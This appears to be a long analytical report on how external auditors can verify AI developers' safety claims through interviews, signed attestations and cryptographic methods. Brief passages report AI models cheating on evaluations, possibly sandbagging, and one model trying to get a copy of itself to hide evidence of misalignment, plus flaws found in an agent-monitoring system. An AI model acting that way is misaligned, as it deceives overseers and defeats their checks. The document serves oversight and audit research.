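Most people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who made these judgments in real time, without training or special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

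Those rates make an auditor's confident impression almost useless as evidence. Suppose an auditor hears 100 answers, ten of them lies, and judges them as well as the people in those studies. The auditor would disbelieve about five of the lies and about 35 of the 90 true answers. About five of the 60 or so answers the auditor believed would be lies, so finding an answer convincing would reduce the chance that it was false only from 10% to about 9%.

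In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Jessen Hobson and colleagues (2017) had experienced auditors listen to chief executives speaking on calls with investors, including some whose companies later turned out to have misreported their accounts. Auditors told to listen for signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words and beliefs conflict, detected deception better than the others. This is encouraging, but the auditors were listening to recordings and couldn't ask questions. It would be a stretch to assume that the same instruction would help auditors interview an engineer about a training method.

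More recently, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies in which people detected lies no better than chance when they followed their intuition, but consistently did better when told to consider only how detailed each account was. An auditor dealing with secret evidence should be wary of this cue, because an honest engineer protecting classified information will also leave out details and could easily be mistaken for a liar.

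Interviewers seem to gain far more from having some evidence of their own. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees question suspects in a mock crime. The researchers had taught some trainees to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, so that guilty suspects would contradict evidence they didn't know about. These trainees judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. The experiment gave the interviewers useful evidence, while an auditor may have little if a developer withholds its records. But even a few dates from public announcements or another company's invoices can serve the same purpose.

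### How to get more from an interview

The auditor should choose whom to interview, preferably by finding names in documents that the developer wrote for other purposes. A release ticket, for example, shows who approved a model, and a test program's change history shows who edited the program. The engineers who ran a test often know things that their managers don't. Former employees are worth interviewing too, although the developer may first have to release them from a confidentiality agreement.

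Interviewees should also speak alone, before they have discussed the events with each other. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues (2003) showed pairs of people different films of the same event, so that each saw details the other did not. Of those who then discussed it with their partner, 71% later reported something they had learned only from the discussion. Three engineers who have prepared together with the company's lawyer may therefore provide little more evidence than one would, even if all three are sincere.

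The best interview questions have answers that somebody could check. For example, an auditor can ask who ran the biology tests on the released version, on what date, and where the results are stored. Those answers lead to a calendar entry, a file or another person. Asking whether the company took the tests seriously is less useful, because almost anyone will say yes.

A developer might refuse to show its approval log for a model that it announced on Wednesday 4 March. Two managers, interviewed separately, say the safety team approved the model on Tuesday, but the engineer who prepared it for release remembers waiting for the approval until Thursday. She may have the wrong week, but the managers' agreement doesn't prove that she does. The auditor can ask her what she was waiting for, request her messages from those two days, and interview the managers again. If the developer refuses to provide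 the messages as well, the auditor has learned that the approval may have come late but can't establish that it did.

Interviews are also a poor substitute for testing when the claim is about how a system works today. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and METR reported in October 2026 that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. The engineers who built the system could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning flaws they hadn't found.

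Interviews would be more reliable if lying to an auditor were risky. In Britain it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a materially misleading statement to a company's auditor. The Illinois AI law forbids developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it isn't clear that this would cover an engineer's oral answer to an auditor.

### Witnesses who are not allowed to answer

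An engineer with a security clearance who has seen a classified test result is not allowed to describe it to an auditor who lacks clearance, and she may not even be allowed to say that the test took place. When she says "I can't discuss that", the auditor can't tell whether a government has classified the subject, the company's lawyers have told her not to talk about it, or she doesn't know the answer and doesn't want to admit it.

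An auditor shouldn't infer a good or bad result from an interviewee's refusal to answer. People who handle secrets try to give the same reply whatever the truth is. If an interviewee denied the warnings that were never given and refused to answer only about the real ones, her refusals would reveal which were real. A change in what she will discuss may mean more. If she talked freely about government tests of three earlier models but won't talk about tests of the fourth, something has changed, though it may only be the rules. An auditor asking about 2026 should expect such a change, since the government tightened its secrecy around model testing that summer.

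The auditor can still find out who imposed the restriction. A developer can release its staff from its own confidentiality rules and waive its own legal privilege, but it can't lift a government's classification. So the auditor should ask the developer's security officer to state in writing which of these applies and, if the subject is classified, which agency to approach. If the developer won't say, the auditor has no basis for telling readers that a government caused the gap.

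Some facts around a secret may not be secret themselves. An auditor could ask:

- Who at the company received government findings about this model, and when?
- Did those people take part in the decision to release it?
- Did the company change a safeguard, the release date or the list of customers in the following weeks?
- Did anybody ask the agency for more detail, and did they get it?

The security officer should see these questions before the interview, because even a date can be classified. The auditor shouldn't coax hints out of interviewees. An interviewee could break the law by accident, and the auditor would then have information they may not lawfully keep or publish.

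Suppose two executives separately confirm that an agency briefed them on 4 May, and the release records show a stricter hacking filter on 9 May and a release on 20 May. The auditor can report that people who had heard the agency's findings approved the release, and that the company tightened a filter between the briefing and the release. This evidence doesn't establish whether the findings were favourable, whether the filter fixed whatever the agency had found, or whether the agency told the executives everything it knew.

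### When the company picks the witnesses

METR says investigators of an AI incident need to be able to interview staff, among other things, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow interviews, but OpenAI selects the employees Apollo Research may question. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, adds that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce can likewise question only researchers whom OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

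OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who discusses its trade secrets. But the rule on approaches is hard to defend in an audit, because it deters the people an auditor would most like to hear from. An engineer who thinks her manager buried a test result could tell the assessors only with her employer's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, argued in the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She said only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

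Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This partly follows the accountants' rule on inquiry, and it keeps office rumours out of a public report. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to back up testimony against itself. As a safeguard, the terms that thezvi reproduces allow Apollo to publish that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits the conclusions.

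Anthropic's open call for volunteers was fairer than a list of approved names, but volunteers aren't a random sample either. Either contented or aggrieved employees may be more willing to come forward, and someone who made a serious mistake probably won't. It would be better to let the auditor draw names from everyone who worked on the model and require the company to give a written reason for any objection to a name.

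### Fear of retaliation

In early October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published their accounts of why. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

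Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

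OpenAI rejects their account. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR report carried by KJZZ, 2026). It also shared an internal memo with NPR that read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

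Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers did and the researchers deny that it was serious. OpenAI may have legal reasons for giving so little detail. Whoever is right, auditors have a problem, because employees have seen the company dismiss METR's main contact shortly after an investigation that embarrassed it, and they don't know what exactly he is supposed to have done wrong. The researchers' letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Until staff know, the cautious course for anyone Apollo interviews is to say as little as possible.

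Interviews establish less if people can't speak freely, which has been a concern at OpenAI. In March 2024 the company returned Sam Altman to its board after an inquiry into his conduct. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Two months later the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Simon Willison, described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life. Those who refused to sign could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI soon announced that it would not take the shares back, and it released most former employees from the ban, but an auditor who interviews people from that period should ask what they signed.

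Whistleblower laws only partly solve the problem, and the Illinois Act doesn't protect employees who report to the auditor. The audit contract could fill some of the gap. The developer could promise all its staff in writing that answering the auditor's questions truthfully breaks no company rule, and agree to tell the auditor about any action it later takes against an interviewee. The auditor could offer a way to get in touch outside the company's systems, and interview enough people on each subject that managers can't work out who said what. The one employee METR interviewed at Anthropic didn't have that last protection.

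## How much can written attestations establish?

An auditor who can't get the records and can't learn enough from interviews can ask the developer for an attestation, a written answer signed by a responsible person. Financial auditors ask for one in every audit but don't base a conclusion on it alone. AI evaluators have begun to collect similar statements, usually unsigned, and some of their published conclusions depend on them.

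### The rule in ISA 580

ISA 580 is the international standard on written attestations in financial audits, which it calls "written representations". XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580* (2011), the New Zealand edition, requires two from the company in every audit. One states that the company has met its responsibility for preparing the accounts. The other states that it has recorded all transactions and given the auditor all the relevant information and access it agreed to give.

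The auditor needs management's statement about information because they can examine every file they receive and still not know what management kept back. But under the standard, a signed statement is never enough evidence on its own for anything it covers, and a reliable one doesn't reduce the other work the auditor must do. If a retailer's managers sign that a warehouse holds €8 million of stock, the auditor still has to count it.

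IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), written by the board's staff, explains that the earlier, looser standard required auditors to get a signed statement on important matters when they could not reasonably expect other evidence to exist. The board dropped this requirement because it feared that auditors would rely too much on signatures. It thought such cases would be extremely rare, and that in those cases the auditor should consider whether the missing evidence weakens the opinion. These cases are common in AI audits, so auditors will often be tempted to accept a signature in place of the missing evidence, even though the lack of other evidence doesn't make a signature more reliable.

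If managers refuse to sign a requested statement, the auditor discusses it with them, reconsiders their integrity and decides how the refusal affects the opinion. If the company won't give either of the two compulsory statements, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. Most commenters on the draft opposed this automatic disclaimer because it left the auditor no room to judge how serious the refusal was. The IAASB kept it because it considered a refusal strong evidence of unresolved problems, even if the audit had gone well until then. It also argued that an auditor who can't tell whether the information is complete can't confine the possible error to one figure.

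The argument about completeness also applies to AI. If a developer won't confirm in writing that it has handed over every test of dangerous capabilities it ran, the auditor doesn't know which of the developer's safety claims any missing tests would undermine.

### METR's assurance checklist

In the summer of 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR could measure how well the model did its tasks, but the scores would mean little if training had taught the model to hide its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" of questions for the developer and reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

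OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three of METR's key assumptions, with examples of what OpenAI asserted in support of each. According to the card, METR believed this background information gave it much more confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. The public saw only summaries. In an online reply about METR's own report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions included details and specific language from the checklist but did not affect the conclusions.

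METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR's report pairs five assumptions with OpenAI's assertions. The first two columns below summarise the report's table, and the third adds what would be in doubt if an assertion were false.

| METR's assumption | What OpenAI asserted | What would be in doubt if this were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead the tests | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR's finding of no deliberate underperformance, and so its measurement of the model's ability |
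| The model is not much better than existing ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | The measured abilities fit the growth in training compute; there is no particular reason to think the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's view that the model probably couldn't mislead it without leaving traces |
| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts the core results; OpenAI has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The measurement of ability, which could be far too low |
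| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or give it security-critical functions without some human oversight | METR's view that tampering was unlikely |
| METR's upper limit for the next six months is reasonable | Confidential information | The forecast that further development would pose little risk |

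Under its table, METR wrote, "We have not independently verified these statements, and assume they are true". The report doesn't name anyone at OpenAI who gave the answers or mention a signature, so the answers are weaker than the statements ISA 580 requires.

METR mainly measured the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR then projected an upper limit of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and allowed for up to 20 hours. It concluded that, if the trend held, the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the six months to April 2026 was very low.

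METR reviewed the model's written reasoning in 81 test runs and found no sign that it considered underperforming on purpose. But if OpenAI had trained the model not to write down bad intentions, the reasoning might show no such sign even if the model was holding back, and the time horizon could be an underestimate. METR had some other evidence that the model's abilities were limited. For example, two versions of the model failed all five attempts at each of two long programming projects. But a model that was hiding its abilities could have failed those on purpose too.

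The six-month forecast depends in a different way on what OpenAI told METR. METR had to guess how long OpenAI might have had an equally capable model before the release, and assumed 60 days. If the true figure had been a year, the projection would have started much too low. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in this assumption. Since readers don't know what OpenAI asserted, they couldn't recognise it as false even if the facts later became public.

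A false assertion about internal use would damage the measurement less, because METR ran those tests itself. It would mainly weaken the conclusion about tampering. Some of OpenAI's answers therefore matter more than others, and a report that identified them would help readers decide which to question. METR did publish the table, which showed readers where it had relied on the company's word. It also warned that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

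When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR arguably had to rely on the company more this time because its own measurement was unreliable. Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

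OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this disclosure somewhat reassuring, since a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably detect worse. The disclosure also deserves more weight than a denial would, because it went against OpenAI's interest and companies seldom invent faults in their own products. But METR warned that if later models show fewer faults, they may only have learned to hide them. It thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation, without deep access to internal systems, could not check for this. A future statement that OpenAI has found no incidents could therefore be true even if the model has faults that OpenAI failed to detect.

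### A mistake that the signer could not have known about

OpenAI later found that it had made a mistake of the kind METR's checklist covers, though in other models. During reinforcement learning (RL), programs that grade a model's answers had also been able to read some models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI tries to avoid this because it can put pressure on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI discovered the mistake only after building an automated scanner and running it on past training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of the RL episodes for three of its models.

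OpenAI did not list GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among the affected models, so the assurance it gave METR in November 2025 may well have been true. But if METR had asked about one of the affected models before the scan, an honest OpenAI employee could have given the same assurance and been wrong.

OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer had to decide how to treat points for which OpenAI did not share the evidence, and considered three approaches:

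- Assume the best, meaning that the missing information supports the company. OpenAI's argument then looked very reasonable.
- Ignore any claim that comes without evidence. The argument then looked somewhat weaker.
- Assume the worst, meaning that the company chose what to report in order to persuade. The argument was then not convincing at all.

In its report on Codex-Max, METR openly assumes the best about OpenAI's assertions. An audit report could also state what the auditor would conclude without such assertions, which would show readers how much of the conclusion depends on trust. Redwood's questions led OpenAI to update its post with answers on all the points the reviewer considered most important. An auditor offered a bare assurance should likewise ask for the evidence behind it before accepting a signed statement.

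### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation to publish anything it learned only from employees, but it may report a refusal to attest. In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI confirmed that it has a process for giving statements about what assessors learn informally.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish the claim, and readers can be fairly sure it is true because the company had no reason to make it up. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it doesn't need the attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest and there are no logs, Apollo can report only the refusal, and readers can't tell whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI didn't want to confirm an embarrassing fact.

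OpenAI would attest more readily to good news, such as the monitor having run all month, than to bad news. Apollo could use this by asking OpenAI to sign the reassuring version. If the monitor did run throughout August, OpenAI would have little reason not to sign, so a refusal would be much more informative than a refusal to confirm the engineer's story. This works only if Apollo may also publish what it asked OpenAI to sign. Readers would learn very little from a report that OpenAI "declined one request about monitoring."

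UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to conceal data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It isn't clear whether this promise covers attestations. OpenAI could also leave a request unanswered, so the process needs a deadline after which Apollo can treat silence as a refusal.

Asking for an attestation can also expose a source. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question, so a request about a week in August could point to the two or three people who knew. After the dismissals in October, employees have reason to worry about this. Apollo could reduce the risk by asking for the same list of attestations at fixed dates, whatever it has heard.

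### What a signature does to the odds

An example can show how much an attestation should change an auditor's mind. Its figures are invented because nobody has measured how often AI developers sign false statements.

Suppose that 10% of developers have a hidden safety problem, and that an auditor asks each developer to sign that it has none. A sound developer signs 98% of the time, and now and then refuses because its lawyers are cautious. A developer with a problem signs 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 developers, 900 are sound and 882 of them sign. Of the 100 with a problem, 60 sign. The chance that a developer that signed has a problem is therefore:

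60 / (60 + 882) ≈ 6.4%

The signature lowers the chance of a problem only from 10% to 6.4%. A refusal raises it to about 69%, because 40 of the 58 developers that refuse have a problem. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Situation | Sound developers that sign | Developers with a problem that sign | Chance of a problem after a signature | Chance of a problem after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
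| Basic case | 98% | 60% | 6.4% | 69% |
| Penalties deter false signatures | 98% | 20% | 2.2% | 82% |
| Same penalties, but half the time the signer doesn't know about the problem | 98% | 59% | 6.3% | 69% |
| No penalties, and lawyers advise many sound developers not to sign | 70% | 60% | 8.7% | 13% |
| A secrecy rule forbids everyone to sign | 0% | 0% | No signatures | 10% |

A signature is strong evidence only if a developer with a problem would probably have refused to sign. This is why Wirecard's trustee letters were such weak evidence. For a refusal to be strong evidence of a problem, nearly every sound developer must be willing to sign. That can fairly be assumed in company accounts, where signing is routine and a refusal leads the auditor to disclaim an opinion. AI developers have no such routine yet, so a refusal may reflect only a lawyer's caution. Refusals would become more informative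 if audit contracts required the same few statements from every developer.

Extra signatures from one developer also add less evidence than independent ones would, because a company that signs one false statement will probably sign another. If the signatures were independent, a second one in the basic case would lower the chance of a problem to about 4%. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's answers to METR.

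### Wording, knowledge and penalties

A developer can sign a carefully worded statement that is true but leaves out what the auditor wanted to know. According to the summary of OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5, there were no known techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. According to the summary for Codex-Max three months later, OpenAI had shared any such techniques with METR. The later statement could be true even if OpenAI had several. Readers see only summaries, so METR may have changed the wording, but an auditor should compare each new statement with the last and ask about any change.

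OpenAI's denial covers only "direct training pressure" on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, as can training on text from an earlier model with the same fault. A developer could do both and still truthfully deny any direct pressure.

Managers often want to qualify a statement with "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) lets the auditor accept this wording if the signer has the right responsibilities and knows the subject. The auditor can also ask the signer to confirm that they made suitable enquiries, though under the standard these don't usually need a new formal process. That seems too lenient for AI training, where OpenAI needed an automated scanner to find its own mistake.

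So the statement should include how the signer knows it is true. Someone who signs "We did not grade the model's reasoning" could easily be wrong in good faith. "We scanned every training run for this model on 3 May and found no such grading" describes a check that the auditor can ask to see, and the person who ran the scan is best placed to sign it. The FRC edition considers it appropriate for the board to sign the most critical statements. In an AI audit, these would include the statement that the company has given the auditor everything it agreed to give. Directors know less than engineers about training, but they can order a search and take responsibility for its result.

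Penalties matter too, as the drop from 6.4% to 2.2% in the example suggests. METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol mention a confidentiality agreement that restricts what METR may publish, but no penalty for OpenAI if its answers prove false. The Illinois Act's ban on false statements would probably be easier to apply to a published attestation by a named officer than to a remark in an interview. But because of the Act's good-faith exception, a signer who never looked for a problem may be safer than one who looked and found it. The exception gives less protection when the statement describes a specific check, because the signer knows whether the check took place.

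### When a statement expires

Under ISA 580, the company must date its statements as near as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it. If it signs a statement early in the audit, the auditor may need an updated version. Managers who have just joined must still make statements covering the whole period under audit, which would be useful at AI companies, where senior staff often leave.

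The Codex-Max evaluation shows that a written statement can need reconfirming within days. METR sent its checklist on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. OpenAI didn't tell METR which version of the model was final until 11 November, and warned a day later that a bug might have affected that version's results. METR collected most of its published results after the warning, but its timeline doesn't list any updated answers. The bug may have been unrelated to the checklist, but an auditor following ISA 580 would still, before publishing, have asked OpenAI to confirm its answers for the final version.

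Statements about how a company uses a model can become outdated even faster. OpenAI could truthfully tell METR on Monday that it did not rely on Codex-Max for critical safety work, then begin relying on it on Friday. An attestation like this should include the model version and the date, and commit the developer to tell the auditor if the facts change.

### When secrecy prevents a signature

Suppose an auditor asks the NSA to confirm that a model did badly on the agency's secret hacking tests, and the agency replies that it never comments on individual models. If it would give that reply whatever the results were, the auditor's 10% estimate of the chance of a problem shouldn't change. The same is true when a secrecy law stops a developer from signing an attestation. Under ISA 580, a refusal to sign would normally count against management's integrity, but it shouldn't when the law forbids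 signing. The auditor still lacks the evidence, however, and can't treat the claim as supported.

The auditor should check that the agency stays silent in every case. If it let half of the sound developers announce a good result and never announced a bad one, 450 sound developers and 100 with a problem would have no announced result. A developer with no announced result would then have about an 18% chance of having a problem.

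A developer may still be able to sign a statement that a government imposed the restriction. If the developer could lawfully sign but refuses, the auditor can treat that as an ordinary refusal, because the developer can no longer attribute it to the government.

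## Can technical methods verify a claim without revealing the evidence?

An auditor can sometimes check a fact about a file or a model that its holder won't show. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have developed four methods the auditor could use: commitments, secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and the information barriers designed for nuclear warheads. Anyone can use a commitment today at almost no cost. Google has tried an enclave on one of its commercial models, but zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for the largest models. All four methods can establish narrow facts, but a developer could pass any of these checks and still mislead its auditor.

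### Sealing a file with a commitment

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

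Suppose the NSA finishes a classified report on a model's hacking ability in March.

1. The agency adds a long random number to the report. Otherwise an outsider could guess the text of a short report, compute the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the report and the number together. With the common SHA-256 formula, the result is 64 characters long.
3. It publishes the fingerprint with the date and locks away the report and the number.
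4. In October, the agency gives both to a reader with a clearance, who computes the fingerprint again.
5. If the fingerprints match, the reader tells the developer's auditor that this is the March report and, as far as secrecy rules allow, whether it supports the developer's claim.

A matching fingerprint proves that the report existed in March and hasn't been edited since. It doesn't prove that the report was correct, and the auditor still has to trust the reader's account of it. The agency could also fingerprint two reports, one favourable and one not, and later produce only the favourable one. Publishing one fingerprint for a numbered list of all its tests would make that harder.

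*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) applies the idea to North Korea. North Korean diplomats could hand over a 256- or 512-bit message that commits the country to a database of its entire nuclear and missile programmes, without revealing any of the contents. Inspectors would then check the declaration step by step, gaining confidence with each successful inspection.

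A developer could commit to its whole log of safety tests in the same way and let the auditor open entries at random. If 50 of 1,000 entries were false, and the auditor could check each opened entry against another record, opening 60 would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false entry. To find tests that the developer had left out of the log, the auditor would need outside evidence, such as a contractor's invoice.

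### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is protected hardware that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company running the computer can't read it. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed results come out.

Both sides need to know what software the chip is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of its software. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software it has approved, and uploads its secrets only if the two match. This check is called remote attestation, and is unrelated to the signed statements that auditors collect from managers.

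OpenMined, a nonprofit, tested one method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). They used PySyft, OpenMined's software for letting outsiders run approved code on data they can't see, and a secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. After Anthropic and the institute approved the code, the real model and questions went to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave sent the researcher the results and then shut down. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and human review and approval took the rest.

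However, neither side used real secrets. The "secret" model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the "secret" questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial fell short of its main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

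In August 2026 Google announced a trial that involved real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights. The published accounts describe the method but do not give the model's scores.

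*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cloud company and a chip maker would ordinarily have to collude to break an enclave's protection. But in this trial, AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which also ran the cloud and the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because rebuilding Google's software from open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted these weaknesses, which seems reasonable for a trial with a cooperative company. An auditor who suspected the developer of cheating would want a cloud run by another company and an independent check of the attestation.

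Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also fitted on a single chip, which the largest models don't. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test on a much larger model by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave of eight chips and recorded its internal activity. The enclave made the model 33% slower when its activity was being recorded, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. The difference arises because recording forces the computer to send the chips their instructions one at a time, and every message crosses an encrypted link. A one-third slowdown is tolerable for an audit. But the figures come from Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave, and GLM-5.1's weights are public, so again no secret was at risk.

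*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let auditors look inside secret models for things that ordinary questions can miss, such as abilities the model is suppressing or dangerous knowledge the developer claims to have removed. It would add a standard interface to the enclave that shows auditors selected signals from the model without revealing the weights. It would also add a controlled exit that limits how much information auditors could take away, because a thief might reconstruct part of a model from enough measurements.

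The proposal calls the enclave technology production-ready but says that the interface still has to be built and tested. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that this kind of computing has inherent security limits, is very difficult to use securely, and still requires trust in the hardware and software supply chain. Both assessments could be right, since an enclave that is secure enough for a hospital's records may not be secure enough for model weights that foreign intelligence agencies want to steal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that it is unclear how well current enclaves would withstand a determined attack, and that new chips might be necessary.

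Enclaves also address only some of a developer's reasons for refusing access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. Google supported the study, which was done for the British defence think tank RUSI.

| What the auditor can do | Risk of model theft | Other risks rated high |
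|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | Getting round the safeguards |
| Read the model's internals | High | Accidental exposure |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Tampering, getting round the safeguards, misuse as a weapon, lingering access |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates. The study recommends enclaves against theft and accidental exposure, and makes the developer responsible for them. But an enclave can't stop someone from using the model's answers to train a copy, because the answers have to leave the enclave. So the study also recommends reviews of the auditor's questions, contractual bans on collecting answers to train a copy, and passwords that expire. It found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access, so each auditor has to negotiate these precautions with each developer.

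### Proving a calculation with a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without showing the numbers that went into it. A developer could commit to its model's weights, run the model on an auditor's question, and return the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor checks the proof with ordinary software and doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company.

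Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) would take about 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments.

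Newer work is faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model to process a 512-token text, although the figure covers only some of the model's operations. At that rate, a 1,000-question test would take a day and a half. GLM-5.1 is 57 times larger than that model. Proving time in *zkLLMPoT* rose only about eightfold as the models became 104 times larger, so a simple extrapolation to GLM-5.1 would look encouraging. But memory may be the obstacle, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that memory capacity limits what a machine can prove at all before other bottlenecks limit its speed.

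*Towards Verifiable AI* describes an alternative that needs much less computation. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, which takes 6 milliseconds, and then opens a small part of it for checking. But the developer has to reveal the weights in that part, and a spot check can miss an error elsewhere.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for simple arithmetic on sealed records. A developer could prove that every score in a committed log is below its danger threshold without revealing any of the scores. The proof would not show that the scores are accurate, because a false score below the threshold would also pass.

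### Getting a yes or no from an information barrier

Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, without learning how it works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires any method to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. By then, fear of leaks had kept such methods out of practical use for more than fifty years.

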